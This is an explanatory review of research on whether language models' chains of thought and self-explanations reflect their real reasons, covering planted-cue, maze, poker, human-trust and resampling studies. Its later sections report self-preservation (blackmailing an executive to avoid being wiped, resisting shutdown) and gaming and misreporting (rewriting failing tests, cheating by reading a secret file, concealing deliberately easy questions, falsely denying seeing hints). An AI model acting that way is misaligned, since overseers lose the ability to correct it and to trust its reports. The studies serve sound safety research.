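On average, 86% of these participants trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a sound one. The plans were well organized and covered most of what the user had asked for, which He and colleagues suggest made them convincing even when they were wrong. The high trust in flawed plans is more surprising because all three were for tasks that people in a pilot study had considered risky, and people generally trusted a plan less when they thought the task was risky.

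The two tasks that almost always failed did so for different reasons. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it missed one of them. A careful reader could have noticed this, because the tutorial explained the rule. The trip plan was sound, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, which a reader could not have foreseen from the plan. Across all four groups, the assistant produced the wrong result in 235 of the 717 cases where it had a top-rated plan.

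He et al. count a person's trust as well calibrated if it matches the plan's rating. By this measure, 3–27% of each group had calibrated trust in the flawed plans, compared with 75–97% for the sound ones. But the measure counts trust in the credit card plan as mistaken, although that plan worked 78% of the time, and trust in the trip plan as correct. Neither a high rating nor a user's trust reliably meant that the assistant would get the task right.

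Letting people edit the plans helped little. The average rating of the currency plan rose from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4, and the assistant then succeeded about one time in eight. But edits lowered the ratings of all three sound plans, from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. For participants who couldn't correct the actions, the success rate on the alarm task was 75% with editing and 95% without. Editing didn't improve calibration either. One participant said they mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

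The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model when the study appeared. Newer models should write fewer flawed plans, but the flaws that remain may be harder to spot. The study also didn't test whether the plans helped people predict or understand the assistant's actions.

For the trip to Japan, checking the actions was more useful than checking the plan. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, the success rate rose from 6% to 23% when they could correct each action. It rose because they could see the unsuitable itinerary and reject it, though most still accepted it.

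## Models given a hint: whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A declared plan lists steps, but a chain of thought often seems to give reasons too. A coding agent might write that a test expects an outdated date format and then rewrite the test. We usually can't check whether this apparent reason is the real one, because we don't know what caused the edit.

Researchers get around this by supplying a cause themselves. They ask a language model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added cue, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". If the model switches to A, the cue probably made the difference, because nothing else changed. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the teacher.

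Suppose a model gives an answer other than A to 100 questions, and 40 of those answers change to A when the researchers add the cue. If 12 of the 40 chains of thought mention the teacher, the model disclosed the cue 30% of the time. The other 60 questions don't count because the cue had no visible effect to disclose.

The best-known early use of this design is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by Turpin, Michael and colleagues. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) credits them with showing that text suggesting a particular answer could significantly change a model's output without being mentioned in its written reasoning. Later studies tested reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) also looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer, and found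 that the reasoning was not always faithful. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that this result surprised many.

Leaving the hint out of an explanation may be harmless, but some models falsely deny seeing one. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes reasoning models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using the hint.

### What a missing mention shows

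A model may switch its answer for reasons other than the cue. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a language model can give different outputs for identical inputs, and that removing a comma can change its answer. If 5 of the 100 answers in the example above would have changed to A after any extra sentence, the cue caused only about 35 of the 40 switches. If all 12 mentions belong to those 35, the disclosure rate is 34% rather than 30%. This error is small, but it would be serious for a weak cue that moved only eight answers. Researchers can estimate the error by adding a neutral sentence instead of the cue and by asking each question several times.

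*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a deeper objection, that a chain of thought can omit a cue without being unfaithful. Suppose the teacher's opinion leads a model to examine option A more closely, and it finds a good argument for A that it would otherwise have missed. If the model writes down that argument and bases its answer on it, the text gives a real cause of the answer and leaves out an earlier one. People's explanations are often selective in the same way.

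Whether the omission matters depends on the question. The argument may satisfy someone who asks "why A?", but someone who asks "why A, rather than the answer you gave before?" needs to hear about the teacher, because that cue is the only difference between the two runs. A planted-cue experiment therefore tests whether the text contains the answer to this contrastive question, but doesn't test everything the text claims.

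Users often care whether an agent's stated reason is the real one. A programmer may accept an agent's explanation that it rewrote a test because the test was out of date. She would probably feel differently if she learned that the agent had left the test alone until somebody added a comment to the file saying that tests could be rewritten.

### Training models to name what swayed them

The disclosure rate has another weakness, which is that a model could score 100% by mentioning the teacher every time, including when the cue made no difference. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use a score that takes account of this:

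| | Cue changed the answer | Cue made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation mentions the cue | faithful | false claim of influence |
| Explanation leaves it out | undisclosed influence | faithful |

The score is the correlation, across a set of questions, between whether the cue changes the answer and whether the model mentions the cue. Suppose the cue changes the answer in 100 cases and makes no difference in another 100. If the model mentions it in 60 of the first 100 and 10 of the second, it scores about 0.52. A model that always mentions the cue, or never does, scores 0.

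Cheah and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. They used two kinds of cue, somebody's opinion about the answer and single words inserted into the question. In their illustrative example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to choose whether he did it to be helpful or to take credit. If the model switches to taking credit when "secretly" is added before "stayed late", a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

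They first trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted cue had changed their answer. In a separate experiment, they used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded outputs more likely. A model received a reward if its explanation mentioned an influential cue or left out one that had made no difference. The table gives the correlations on new questions from the same datasets:

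| Model and cue | Detecting influence, before training | Detecting influence, after training | Disclosing influence, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, inserted word | −0.013 | 0.537 | 0.536 |
| Qwen, inserted word | 0.110 | 0.552 | 0.404 |
| Llama, opinion | 0.036 | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| Qwen, opinion | 0.032 | 0.607 | 0.607 |

The paper prints the same figures for detecting and disclosing the influence of opinions, which may be a copying error. Going by the rows for inserted words, training clearly helped with both detection and disclosure.

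Models that had learned to detect a cue's influence often still wrote that the cue had not affected their decision. So a misleading explanation doesn't prove that a model lacks the information to give a better one.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models have no access to the process that generates their outputs, and so doubt that self-explanations can be faithful. The trained models could at least predict some of that process's effects, but they may have done so without access to it, by learning which kinds of question a teacher's opinion tends to sway. An outside observer might learn the same thing from the same examples. A reliable prediction would still be useful to a user who wants to know what changed the answer, even if the models have no such access.

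It is unclear how reliable this result is. Cheah and colleagues recorded which cues influenced the original models but didn't update those records as training changed the models' behaviour. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the models' decisions drifting towards the old records. Their program also searched for forms of the inserted word, so it could miss a paraphrase. The models wrote these explanations after answering, which makes them a different kind of text from a chain of thought.

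Learning to disclose one kind of cue mostly didn't carry over to the other. After training on inserted words, Llama scored 0.178 on opinions, while Qwen showed no such transfer. This is a serious limitation because researchers can reward disclosure only for cues they have planted, but users need to know about influences that nobody thought of.

### Larger models and edits to their own inputs

Larger models also seem to give more faithful explanations. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1 billion and more than 70 billion parameters. Each model first labelled a text, for example by judging a film review to be positive. It then had to edit the review as little as possible to change its own judgement to negative, and label the edited version. If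 the label changed, the researchers counted the edit as a faithful explanation, since the model had changed something its answer depended on.

Each doubling of model size raised the share of successful edits by about 12 percentage points, so a model with 64 billion parameters would do about 36 points better than one with 8 billion. Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that people had marked as evidence for the label.

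Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the key evidence for their answer before editing the text. The edits became smaller and matched the human markings better, but they changed the label less often, so the explanations were more plausible but less faithful.

A model can do well on this test largely through general competence. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" will reverse the verdict of almost any model that can read a review, so a successful edit doesn't show that a model has special information about itself. A more informative test would have a different model make the edit. If that model succeeded just as often, the larger models' advantage would come from understanding reviews rather than from explaining themselves.

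### Maze solvers with irrelevant traces

Subbarao Kambhampati's group, which developed model reconciliation, has made the most sweeping case against reading chains of thought as reasons. Pages of loosely worded English are hard to check for valid reasoning, so in *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on a planning problem where a program can check every line of the reasoning.

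The task is to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. A\*, a standard search algorithm, solves it by repeatedly expanding the cell with the lowest sum of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. If the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5), the algorithm records its arrival at the free cell (1, 4) as "create 1 4 c1 c2", where "c1" means one step taken and "c2" means an estimated two remaining. A matching "close" line records that it has finished with a cell. The search trace is the complete list of these lines.

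Valmeekam and colleagues trained models on 500,000 mazes each. Some saw only the maze and the correct path. Others also saw the correct search trace in between, so that they learned to write such a trace before giving a path. A third group learned from swapped traces, each of which belonged to a different maze. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 new mazes that the models solved:

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Path only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
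|---|---|---|---|---|
| branching, without loops | same kind | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| branching, without loops | caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| randomly placed walls | same kind | – | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| randomly placed walls | caves | – | 62.1 | 95.4 |

Writing a trace helped a great deal, even when the trace was for the wrong maze. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they usually did at least as well as the others. When the researchers swapped only some of the training traces, accuracy fell, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. They conclude that a consistent pattern in the text matters more than what the text means.

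A checker also tested the traces of the models that had learned from correct traces. It rejected a trace if any line was impossible, such as one that entered a wall, or if the trace led to a different path from the one given at the end. A valid trace accompanied 97.7% of correct solutions to branching mazes and 81.1% of correct solutions to mazes with randomly placed walls. In a separate experiment with problems harder than any in the training data, the figure was 51.8%.

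Further training that rewarded correct paths raised the share of mazes with random walls that the model trained on them solved from 56.2% to 89.1%. The share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The same training left the traces for branching mazes about as valid as before. Most developers similarly reward reasoning models for the answer, not for the text before it.

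Kambhampati and colleagues argue in a position paper that people should stop treating a model's chain of thought as a record of its reasoning, and should base their trust in an answer on checking the answer. They accept that a chain of thought may contain passages a person could read as sound reasoning. But they consider this an accident of learning from human writing, and expect such passages to become less common as developers train models for correct answers alone.

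The swapped traces prove only that text can help a model without describing the problem. They don't prove that the model trained on correct traces ignored what it wrote, because that model was a different network. On branching mazes, its path almost always matched its trace. It might have derived the path from the trace, or derived both separately from the maze. Researchers could test this by changing a line of the trace while the model is writing it and checking whether the path changes.

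These models were also trained only on mazes, which makes them very different from a model trained on much of the internet. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely consistent results when they trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model on the same data, which makes this difference somewhat less of a concern.

### Being unfaithful and being wrong

The checker in the maze experiments tests whether a trace is correct about the maze. A chain of thought can be correct without being faithful, and vice versa.

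If a model writes that a cell is free when it is a wall, then plans a path through it and fails, the text is wrong but may still be a faithful account of why the model chose that path. Similarly, the delivery robot with the broken sensor truthfully reported why it avoided an open gate. If a model instead copies an answer from a hint and writes a correct proof of it, the proof is unfaithful because the model didn't use it to reach the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues also distinguish correctness from faithfulness, and they worry more about the second case because a convincing explanation can hide the fact that it isn't faithful.

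Checking the steps of a chain of thought can show whether they support the answer, but not whether the model relied on them. That is enough for a mathematician reading a correct proof, who doesn't need to know how the model found it. But a programmer who asks why an agent rewrote her test needs to know what the agent relied on, because she wants to predict whether it will do so again.

### When the text does some of the work

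A planted cue is a particularly hard test for a chain of thought, since a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. In a long calculation, by contrast, the model has to keep its intermediate results somewhere, and the text is an obvious place. If one line works out that 17 × 24 is 408 and a later line adds 50 to get 458, the model probably used the written 408. Anyone who can edit the text can test this by changing 408 to 418 and checking whether the answer becomes 468. We therefore have good reason to expect a chain of thought to be more informative when the model couldn't have reached the answer without it.

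The maze results show why we shouldn't rely on this too heavily. The models needed their traces, as the drop from about 80% to 10% shows, but traces of the wrong maze worked just as well. We can infer from a task's difficulty that the text is useful, but not that its content makes it useful.

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) provide better evidence in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* that the content of the reasoning matters. They took the reasoning one model had written, had another program remove any explicit statement of the answer, and gave the result to other models as if it were their own. Their main test was a set of 100 medical calculations. Pairs of models gave the same answer 25% of the time without any reasoning text, and up to 66% of the time with the shared text.

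The models often agreed on wrong answers too, so the text must have conveyed more than general encouragement to calculate correctly. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, got 45% of the calculations right with no reasoning text and only 24% with text from a much weaker model. The models followed the reasoning they were given even though writing their own barely helped on this task, raising their average accuracy from 29% to 32%.

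This result shows how the text affects its next reader, but not whether the model that wrote it reached its own answer by the same reasoning, just as a lawyer may not believe the argument she presents. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that chains of thought are only padding.

### Agents that explain each move

An agent makes many decisions in a row, so it has many opportunities to give a false reason. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TriEx*, had language-model agents play Texas Hold'em poker and, before each move, state the action they were about to take and the considerations behind it. A rule-based program and a language model then compared each explanation with the action and the state of the game.

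One of the facts Wang and colleagues used was the pot odds, which compare the cost of calling, or staying in the hand, with what a player can win. If the pot holds 80 chips and calling costs 20, calling gains chips on average when the chance of winning is above 20 / (80 + 20) = 20%. If an agent has a 10% chance of winning but calls and says its hand is strong, its justification is implausible. They labelled such explanations "rationalized", along with those that contradicted the action or left out beliefs relevant to the decision.

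Most explanations counted as faithful before any shared cards appeared. Rationalized explanations became much more common once the first three shared cards were on the table, and their share then stayed about the same as more cards and bets followed. Wang and colleagues conclude that faithfulness declines as play becomes more complex, but a single jump followed by a plateau only partly fits that conclusion.

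Their label also mixes the two properties that the maze example separates. The agent with the weak hand may have misjudged its cards and called for the reason it gave, in which case its explanation was faithful even though its judgment was wrong. Complex positions are easier to misjudge, so bad play alone could have produced some of the jump. Wang and colleagues also report that the judging was less reliable in these positions.

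Another part of the study comes closer to testing causes. Each agent kept a written profile of its opponents, with ratings for traits such as aggressiveness. When the researchers changed one rating and nothing else, the agents chose a different action about a quarter of the time, and nearly 90% of the shifts were in the expected direction. The profiles evidently influenced play, so an agent that says it folded because its opponent rarely bluffs could be telling the truth. One could check a particular fold by changing the opponent's bluffing rating and rerunning the decision.

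Agents' comments on how their work is going can also mislead, in a different way. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 an impossible task, in which the program rejected everything they submitted. The models had to rate their strain from 1 to 7 with every tool call. One tool was described as resetting the model's "processing state" and relieving strain, but it did nothing. After using it, the models reported 1.17 points less strain on average, although the task was still impossible. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect.

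In these ratings, the models report a state rather than a reason for an action. Szeider allows that the ratings might be faithful, if reading about relief changes something inside the model that the rating reflects. But a user would be wrong to take a calmer report as a sign of progress, because no model completed the task in any of the 200 runs.

Kambhampati and colleagues exclude tool calls from their criticism. A command to delete a file means the same thing whatever the model wrote beforehand, because its meaning comes from what it does outside the model. The log of an agent's actions is therefore firmer evidence than the text around them, although it records only what the agent did.

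### How people read reasoning text

Even a faithful chain of thought is of little use if people draw the wrong conclusions from it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning influence later ones. They used DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3's reasoning about simple school mathematics. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence.

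In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model's reasoning includes the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." Readers had to choose which of four earlier sentences the model needed in order to write this. The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model started to write about what it should find first. The obvious but incorrect choice is the sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres.

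Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 such questions each. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Neither their education nor their experience with AI made a noticeable difference. Even when at least half of them agreed on an answer, that answer was usually wrong.

The result is striking, but the test is peculiar. The 60 metres also appeared in the original problem, so the model could still find the number after the researchers deleted the sentence that repeated it. A reader who chose that sentence had correctly seen what the later one was about. Deleting sentences one at a time will miss a sentence's influence when the same information appears elsewhere. Readers failed to predict how the model would continue after a deletion, but it isn't clear that they need this skill to follow the reasoning in general.

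People who read a model's reasoning need to notice its mistakes. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports on people who read flawed chains of thought. Their trust in the model depended mainly on whether they agreed with its conclusion, and those who trusted it more detected fewer errors.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who couldn't easily check the answer themselves. They showed high-school graduates answers that DeepSeek-R1 had given to hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each of five groups had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Correct judgements earned a bonus. The middle column of the table follows from the published accuracy and the share of right answers that people accepted:

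| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Answer and full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning text accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and only 2 points more of the wrong ones, and their overall accuracy equalled that of the best group. These results are less negative than the paper's conclusion that reasoning text persuades people without informing them. The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By this measure, the group that saw only the answer did worst, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9%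 for those who saw the full text. The researchers attribute the 47.3% figure to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects.

The position paper cites this study as evidence that reasoning text makes people more likely to accept wrong answers, but a two-point difference between groups this small can't support that claim. The argument for the answer looks somewhat more harmful, and presenting both sides looks somewhat better than anything else, but these gaps could also be due to chance.

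The summaries matter most in practice because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show them to users instead of the full reasoning text. In this study, the summaries were barely better than the answer alone. A summary can also leave out a cue that the model mentioned in its reasoning, such as the teacher.

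## Re-running a language-model agent to test why it acted

Neither a chain of thought nor a summary of it shows which of the stated reasons affected the action. An engineer can test a planner's reasons by changing one fact in its planning model and planning again. The nearest equivalent for a language-model agent is to change one thing in its situation or chain of thought, run it many times, and compare how often it acts the same way with and without the change. Experiments with planted cues do this for single questions.

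Many runs are necessary because a language model can act differently on identical inputs. A programmer who changes the prompt and runs the agent once more can't tell whether a different result comes from her change or from chance.

### Comparing two sets of runs

In an invented example, a programmer tells a coding agent to get the tests to pass. In 60 of 100 runs, it rewrites a failing test, usually explaining that the test expects an outdated date format. She runs it 100 more times while keeping that explanation out of its chain of thought. Then she runs it another 100 times, allowing the explanation again but clarifying the instruction to "get the tests to pass by repairing the function".

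| Version | Runs with a rewritten test | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 of 100 | – | – |
| Stated reason removed | 57 of 100 | −3 | 7.0 |
| Instruction clarified | 2 of 100 | −58 | 5.1 |

The standard error measures how much a difference would typically vary by chance if she repeated the whole experiment. For two rates p₁ and p₂ from n₁ and n₂ runs, it is

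√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

For the stated reason, this is √(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.57 × 0.43/100) ≈ 0.070, or 7.0 points.

The drop of 58 points is more than eleven standard errors, so the wording of the instruction clearly matters. The drop of 3 points is less than half a standard error and could easily be chance. But the stated reason may still have some influence, since the 95% interval runs from a drop of 17 points to a rise of 11. She would need about 2,200 runs of each version for a 3-point difference to reach two standard errors.

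The larger result also does not fully explain why the agent rewrote the test. The unclear instruction allowed the rewrite, but something else must have led the agent to choose it over repairing the function.

### Resampling from a chosen sentence

To remove a reason from a chain of thought, researchers can delete the sentence that gives the reason and everything after it, then let the model continue from there. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method, called resampling, and applied it to a test scenario that Anthropic had published. The prompt gives the model the role of Alex, a company's email assistant. Emails in the inbox show that the company will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and that Kyle, the executive in charge of this, is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing Kyle.

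The researchers collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1, two Qwen models and a version of Llama 3.1 called Nemotron. For each sentence, they then did the following:

1. They cut the text just before the sentence and had the model continue it 100 times.
2. They kept the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning, as judged by a program that compares sentences.
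3. Another language model sorted the final responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.
4. They compared these outcomes with the outcomes when the original sentence was present.

By this measure, every kind of sentence seemed about equally important. One problem with this measure is that a model can write the same idea again later. If it no longer writes "My survival takes precedence" but writes "I must prevent the wipe" two sentences later, the idea may still influence the outcome.

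Macar and colleagues therefore looked for the idea in the rest of the text. Whenever it came back, they cut the text there and resampled again. A sentence's **resilience** is the number of rounds its idea survives. Its **effect** is how much the outcomes change in runs where the idea never returns. They measure the effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p′(k) · ln(p′(k) / p(k)),

where p(k) is the share of runs with outcome k when the sentence is present and p′(k) is the share when its idea is absent. D is 0 if the two sets of shares are the same. In the invented example, with only two outcomes, it is about 0.002 for removing the stated reason and 0.81 for clarifying the instruction.

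### Stated self-preservation and blackmail

Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their effect was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a change of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points if there were just two outcomes and blackmail occurred in 60% of runs. Sentences that formed a plan, such as a proposal to threaten Kyle with exposure, had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences justify a decision after the fact more than they cause it.

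This is good evidence about the effect of the sentences, but weaker evidence about the model's motive. Removing "My survival takes precedence" from the chain of thought leaves the emails about the wipe in the prompt, and the model can respond to them without writing about survival. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether self-preservation plays a part.

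Anthropic's variations of the scenario suggest a more complicated explanation. In one, the prompt gave the model no explicit goal and the replacement system was to have the same priority as the old one, so the threat of replacement was the only clear conflict. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up. Sentence resampling can't separate these causes, because all three could depend on the same emails.

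### Why hand-written edits can mislead

Writing a new sentence into the chain of thought by hand would take less computation than repeatedly sampling from the model. Macar and colleagues tested inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were hand-written, some came from other models, and some came from the same model in a different context. For comparison, they had the model generate many possible next sentences at the same point and picked one with the intended meaning.

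The first three kinds mostly had little effect on the rate of blackmail. The resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and some eliminated blackmail. In one example, the model's reasoning was about whether someone else might have Kyle's passcode. The resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" followed naturally from this, and the model moved on to a different plan. In another run, the model carried on after the hand-written sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this".

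A weak effect from a hand-written edit therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores its reasoning. The model may have ignored that sentence because it didn't fit the rest of the reasoning. However, resampled doubts are usually also more specific than hand-written ones, so the difference in effect may not be due only to where the sentences come from. Resampled sentences may also not have a stronger effect on every task. On maths problems, they had no immediate effect 32% of the time, compared with 9% for hand-written ones.

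Resampling can also trace an influence that isn't mentioned in the chain of thought. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and chose 40 chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied the opening sentences of each into a prompt without the hint and had the model complete the text 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. The hint seems to have biased many small steps, so a reader looking for one false sentence might not find any. These steps seem to include decisions to reconsider, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often with a hint.

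### Changing the instructions

Researchers can test a suspected motive more directly by changing the situation that is supposed to trigger it. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) applies this method to apparent resistance to shutdown. In a test based on one by Palisade Research, an organization that studies risks from AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message said that requesting the next problem would shut the model down. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model made that request immediately, so even looking at a file first counted as non-compliance.

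| Version | Immediate compliance (1,000 runs each) |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Instructions warn of a shutdown and tell the model to allow it | 84% |
| Instructions also give shutdown priority over everything else | 100% |
| As above, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs each. Google DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive. If the model had valued survival for its own sake, it should have resisted more when threatened with being wiped, and it should also have resisted after finishing the task.

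Zero failures in 1,000 runs is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The third version also made two changes at once, giving shutdown priority and telling the model to keep requesting problems. The researchers don't rule out a mild preference for survival, and they note that the model's output often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle.

In comments on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one reader objected that a model may still have a motive even when a clear instruction outweighs it. The model might realize that a shutdown would stop it from finishing almost any task, but give more weight to an explicit order. The researchers replied that avoiding shutdown to finish the current task is different from valuing survival in general, and that the test provides little evidence of the latter. The last version of their test supports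 this reply, because it removed the task to protect without making the order clearer.

The result does not hold for every model and wording. Palisade's follow-up, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 runs with thirteen models and found that behaviour depended on how clear the instruction was and where it appeared in the prompt. Stricter wording mostly reduced resistance. However, Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rate rose from 93% to 97%, so unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation for that model.

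### Several causes at once

In *Why did my model do that?* (2026), Aditya and Gerson describe tests in which unclear instructions were not the only cause of a model's actions. They asked Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, to improve an email seeking investment in a company. One of the company's files showed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning for the investors.

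When the researchers changed the file so that the surveillance no longer raised the same ethical concerns, the rate fell to 35%. It fell to 54% when they wrote in the file that investors faced no risk, and to 56% when they wrote that the company's operations were legal. It approached zero only when they removed several of these reasons together.

These influences ranked differently in the reasons the model gave. When it had to justify its edits to the email, it mentioned protecting investors every time, the law 97% of the time and ethics 84% of the time. But when the researchers asked it to rank its motives, it most often put human rights first, which agrees better with the tests.

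One cause can also hide another, as the researchers found when they changed the country from Myanmar to Sweden:

| Reasons still in the documents | Warnings, Myanmar | Warnings, Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65% | 59% |
| Several removed | 18% | 13% |
| Several removed, and signs that the email misled investors | 19% | 3% |

The country seems to make little difference when the model has other reasons to warn investors, so somebody who tested the country's effect only in the original documents would probably have dismissed it. Ten possible causes give 1,024 combinations, so researchers have to choose a few to test.

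Aditya and Gerson also found a case where a stated reason did affect the model's behaviour. DeepSeek-R1 took a maths test and found a note, supposedly from an earlier copy of itself, in which the copy admitted making the questions too easy. The copy said it had done this to keep models from being used in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, DeepSeek-R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. Keeping sentences about the earlier copy out of its chain of thought reduced this to 33.0%, while attributing the tampering to an employee rather than the copy reduced it to 7.4%. As with the blackmail emails, removing the sentences left the information they were based on in the prompt, which may be why changing that information had a larger effect.

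Changing the source probably changed other things too, such as how trustworthy the note seemed. The researchers found that DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubts about the note at similar rates in both versions. They warn that an edit rarely works as intended the first time, and recommend reading the new runs to see how the model interpreted it.

### Explaining one particular run

The rates describe what an agent tends to do, but users often ask about a single run. In another of Aditya and Gerson's tests, Kimi K2.5 had to guess a secret number from unreliable feedback, and could cheat by reading the file that contained it. It cheated in 6 of 99 runs. When the researchers restarted it after the first paragraph of one of the cheating runs, it cheated in 25 of 29 runs.

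The prompt was the same in all these runs, so it can't explain why the model cheated in some and not in others. The first paragraph of that run, which discussed the rules of the task at length, explains much more. That paragraph was partly due to chance, so a complete answer may have to mention that the model could easily have started differently.

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a way to estimate what would have happened in the same run under a different prompt. The method records the random draws used to select the model's words, then reuses them with an edited prompt. It also estimates the chance events in the environment and repeats them in a simulation. This makes the comparison depend less on luck, but it requires a model of the environment, which most language-model agents don't have.

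### Diagnosis from the log alone

Reading the log of a run takes far less computation than repeating the run. *From Features to Actions* describes a method in which a language model reads a log, without being told whether the agent succeeded, and marks whether the agent kept or broke each of several rules. One rule is that the agent must track the state correctly. An airline-booking agent would break this rule if it treated a cancelled flight as still booked.

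On two sets of tasks, errors of this kind were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. The paper reports that they reduced the probability of success by 49%, but the logs show only a correlation, because a difficult task could cause both the error and the failure. The paper calls written reasoning "necessary but insufficient" and recommends checks such as replaying the run.

Macar and colleagues show that a sentence in a log that seems to explain a decision may have had little effect on it. They had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model decide whether to interview job applicants. After the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", the model rejected the applicant 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the decision. The sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" had a larger effect, raising the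 chance of an interview by up to 7.5 percentage points.

Resampling also produced some confusing results. The paper reports that calling an applicant overqualified often led to a rejection, yet its tables list "So maybe he's overqualified" among the most favourable sentences for four of the eight CVs. These effects were only about one percentage point, so they may be noise or depend on the surrounding text.

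The two approaches work well together. *DoVer* (2025) describes a debugging program that reads a log, picks out a step that may have gone wrong, edits it and runs the agents again to see whether they do better. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for finding the source of failures in groups of agents, lets a program test a suspected mistake by replaying the run up to that point and changing what the agent receives there. If the airline agent succeeds after somebody corrects its record of the booking, the error probably mattered. But an edit that also gives the agent helpful advice could make a run succeed even if it had failed for another reason.

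### What re-running requires

Resampling every sentence in a 50-sentence chain of thought takes 5,000 continuations at 100 per sentence, plus any further rounds needed to keep an idea from returning. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring an agent while it works. Testing a single instruction takes far fewer runs, but the investigator must already suspect that the instruction influenced the agent.

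Researchers also have to reset the agent's environment before each run, which is easy with a copy of a project but not with a live website or an email already sent. Even where a reset is possible, the runs soon diverge. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's chosen action from its list of options at the first step. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and changed runs only 28% of the time, and the two runs were often on very different pages. Researchers can still compare how such runs end, but comparing them step by step makes little sense.

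An imperfect reset could itself change the outcome. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes how a method called ReplayRCA checks for this by restoring the earlier state and repeating the original action as a placebo. If the placebo run also ends differently from the first run, the difference can't be attributed to the changed action alone.

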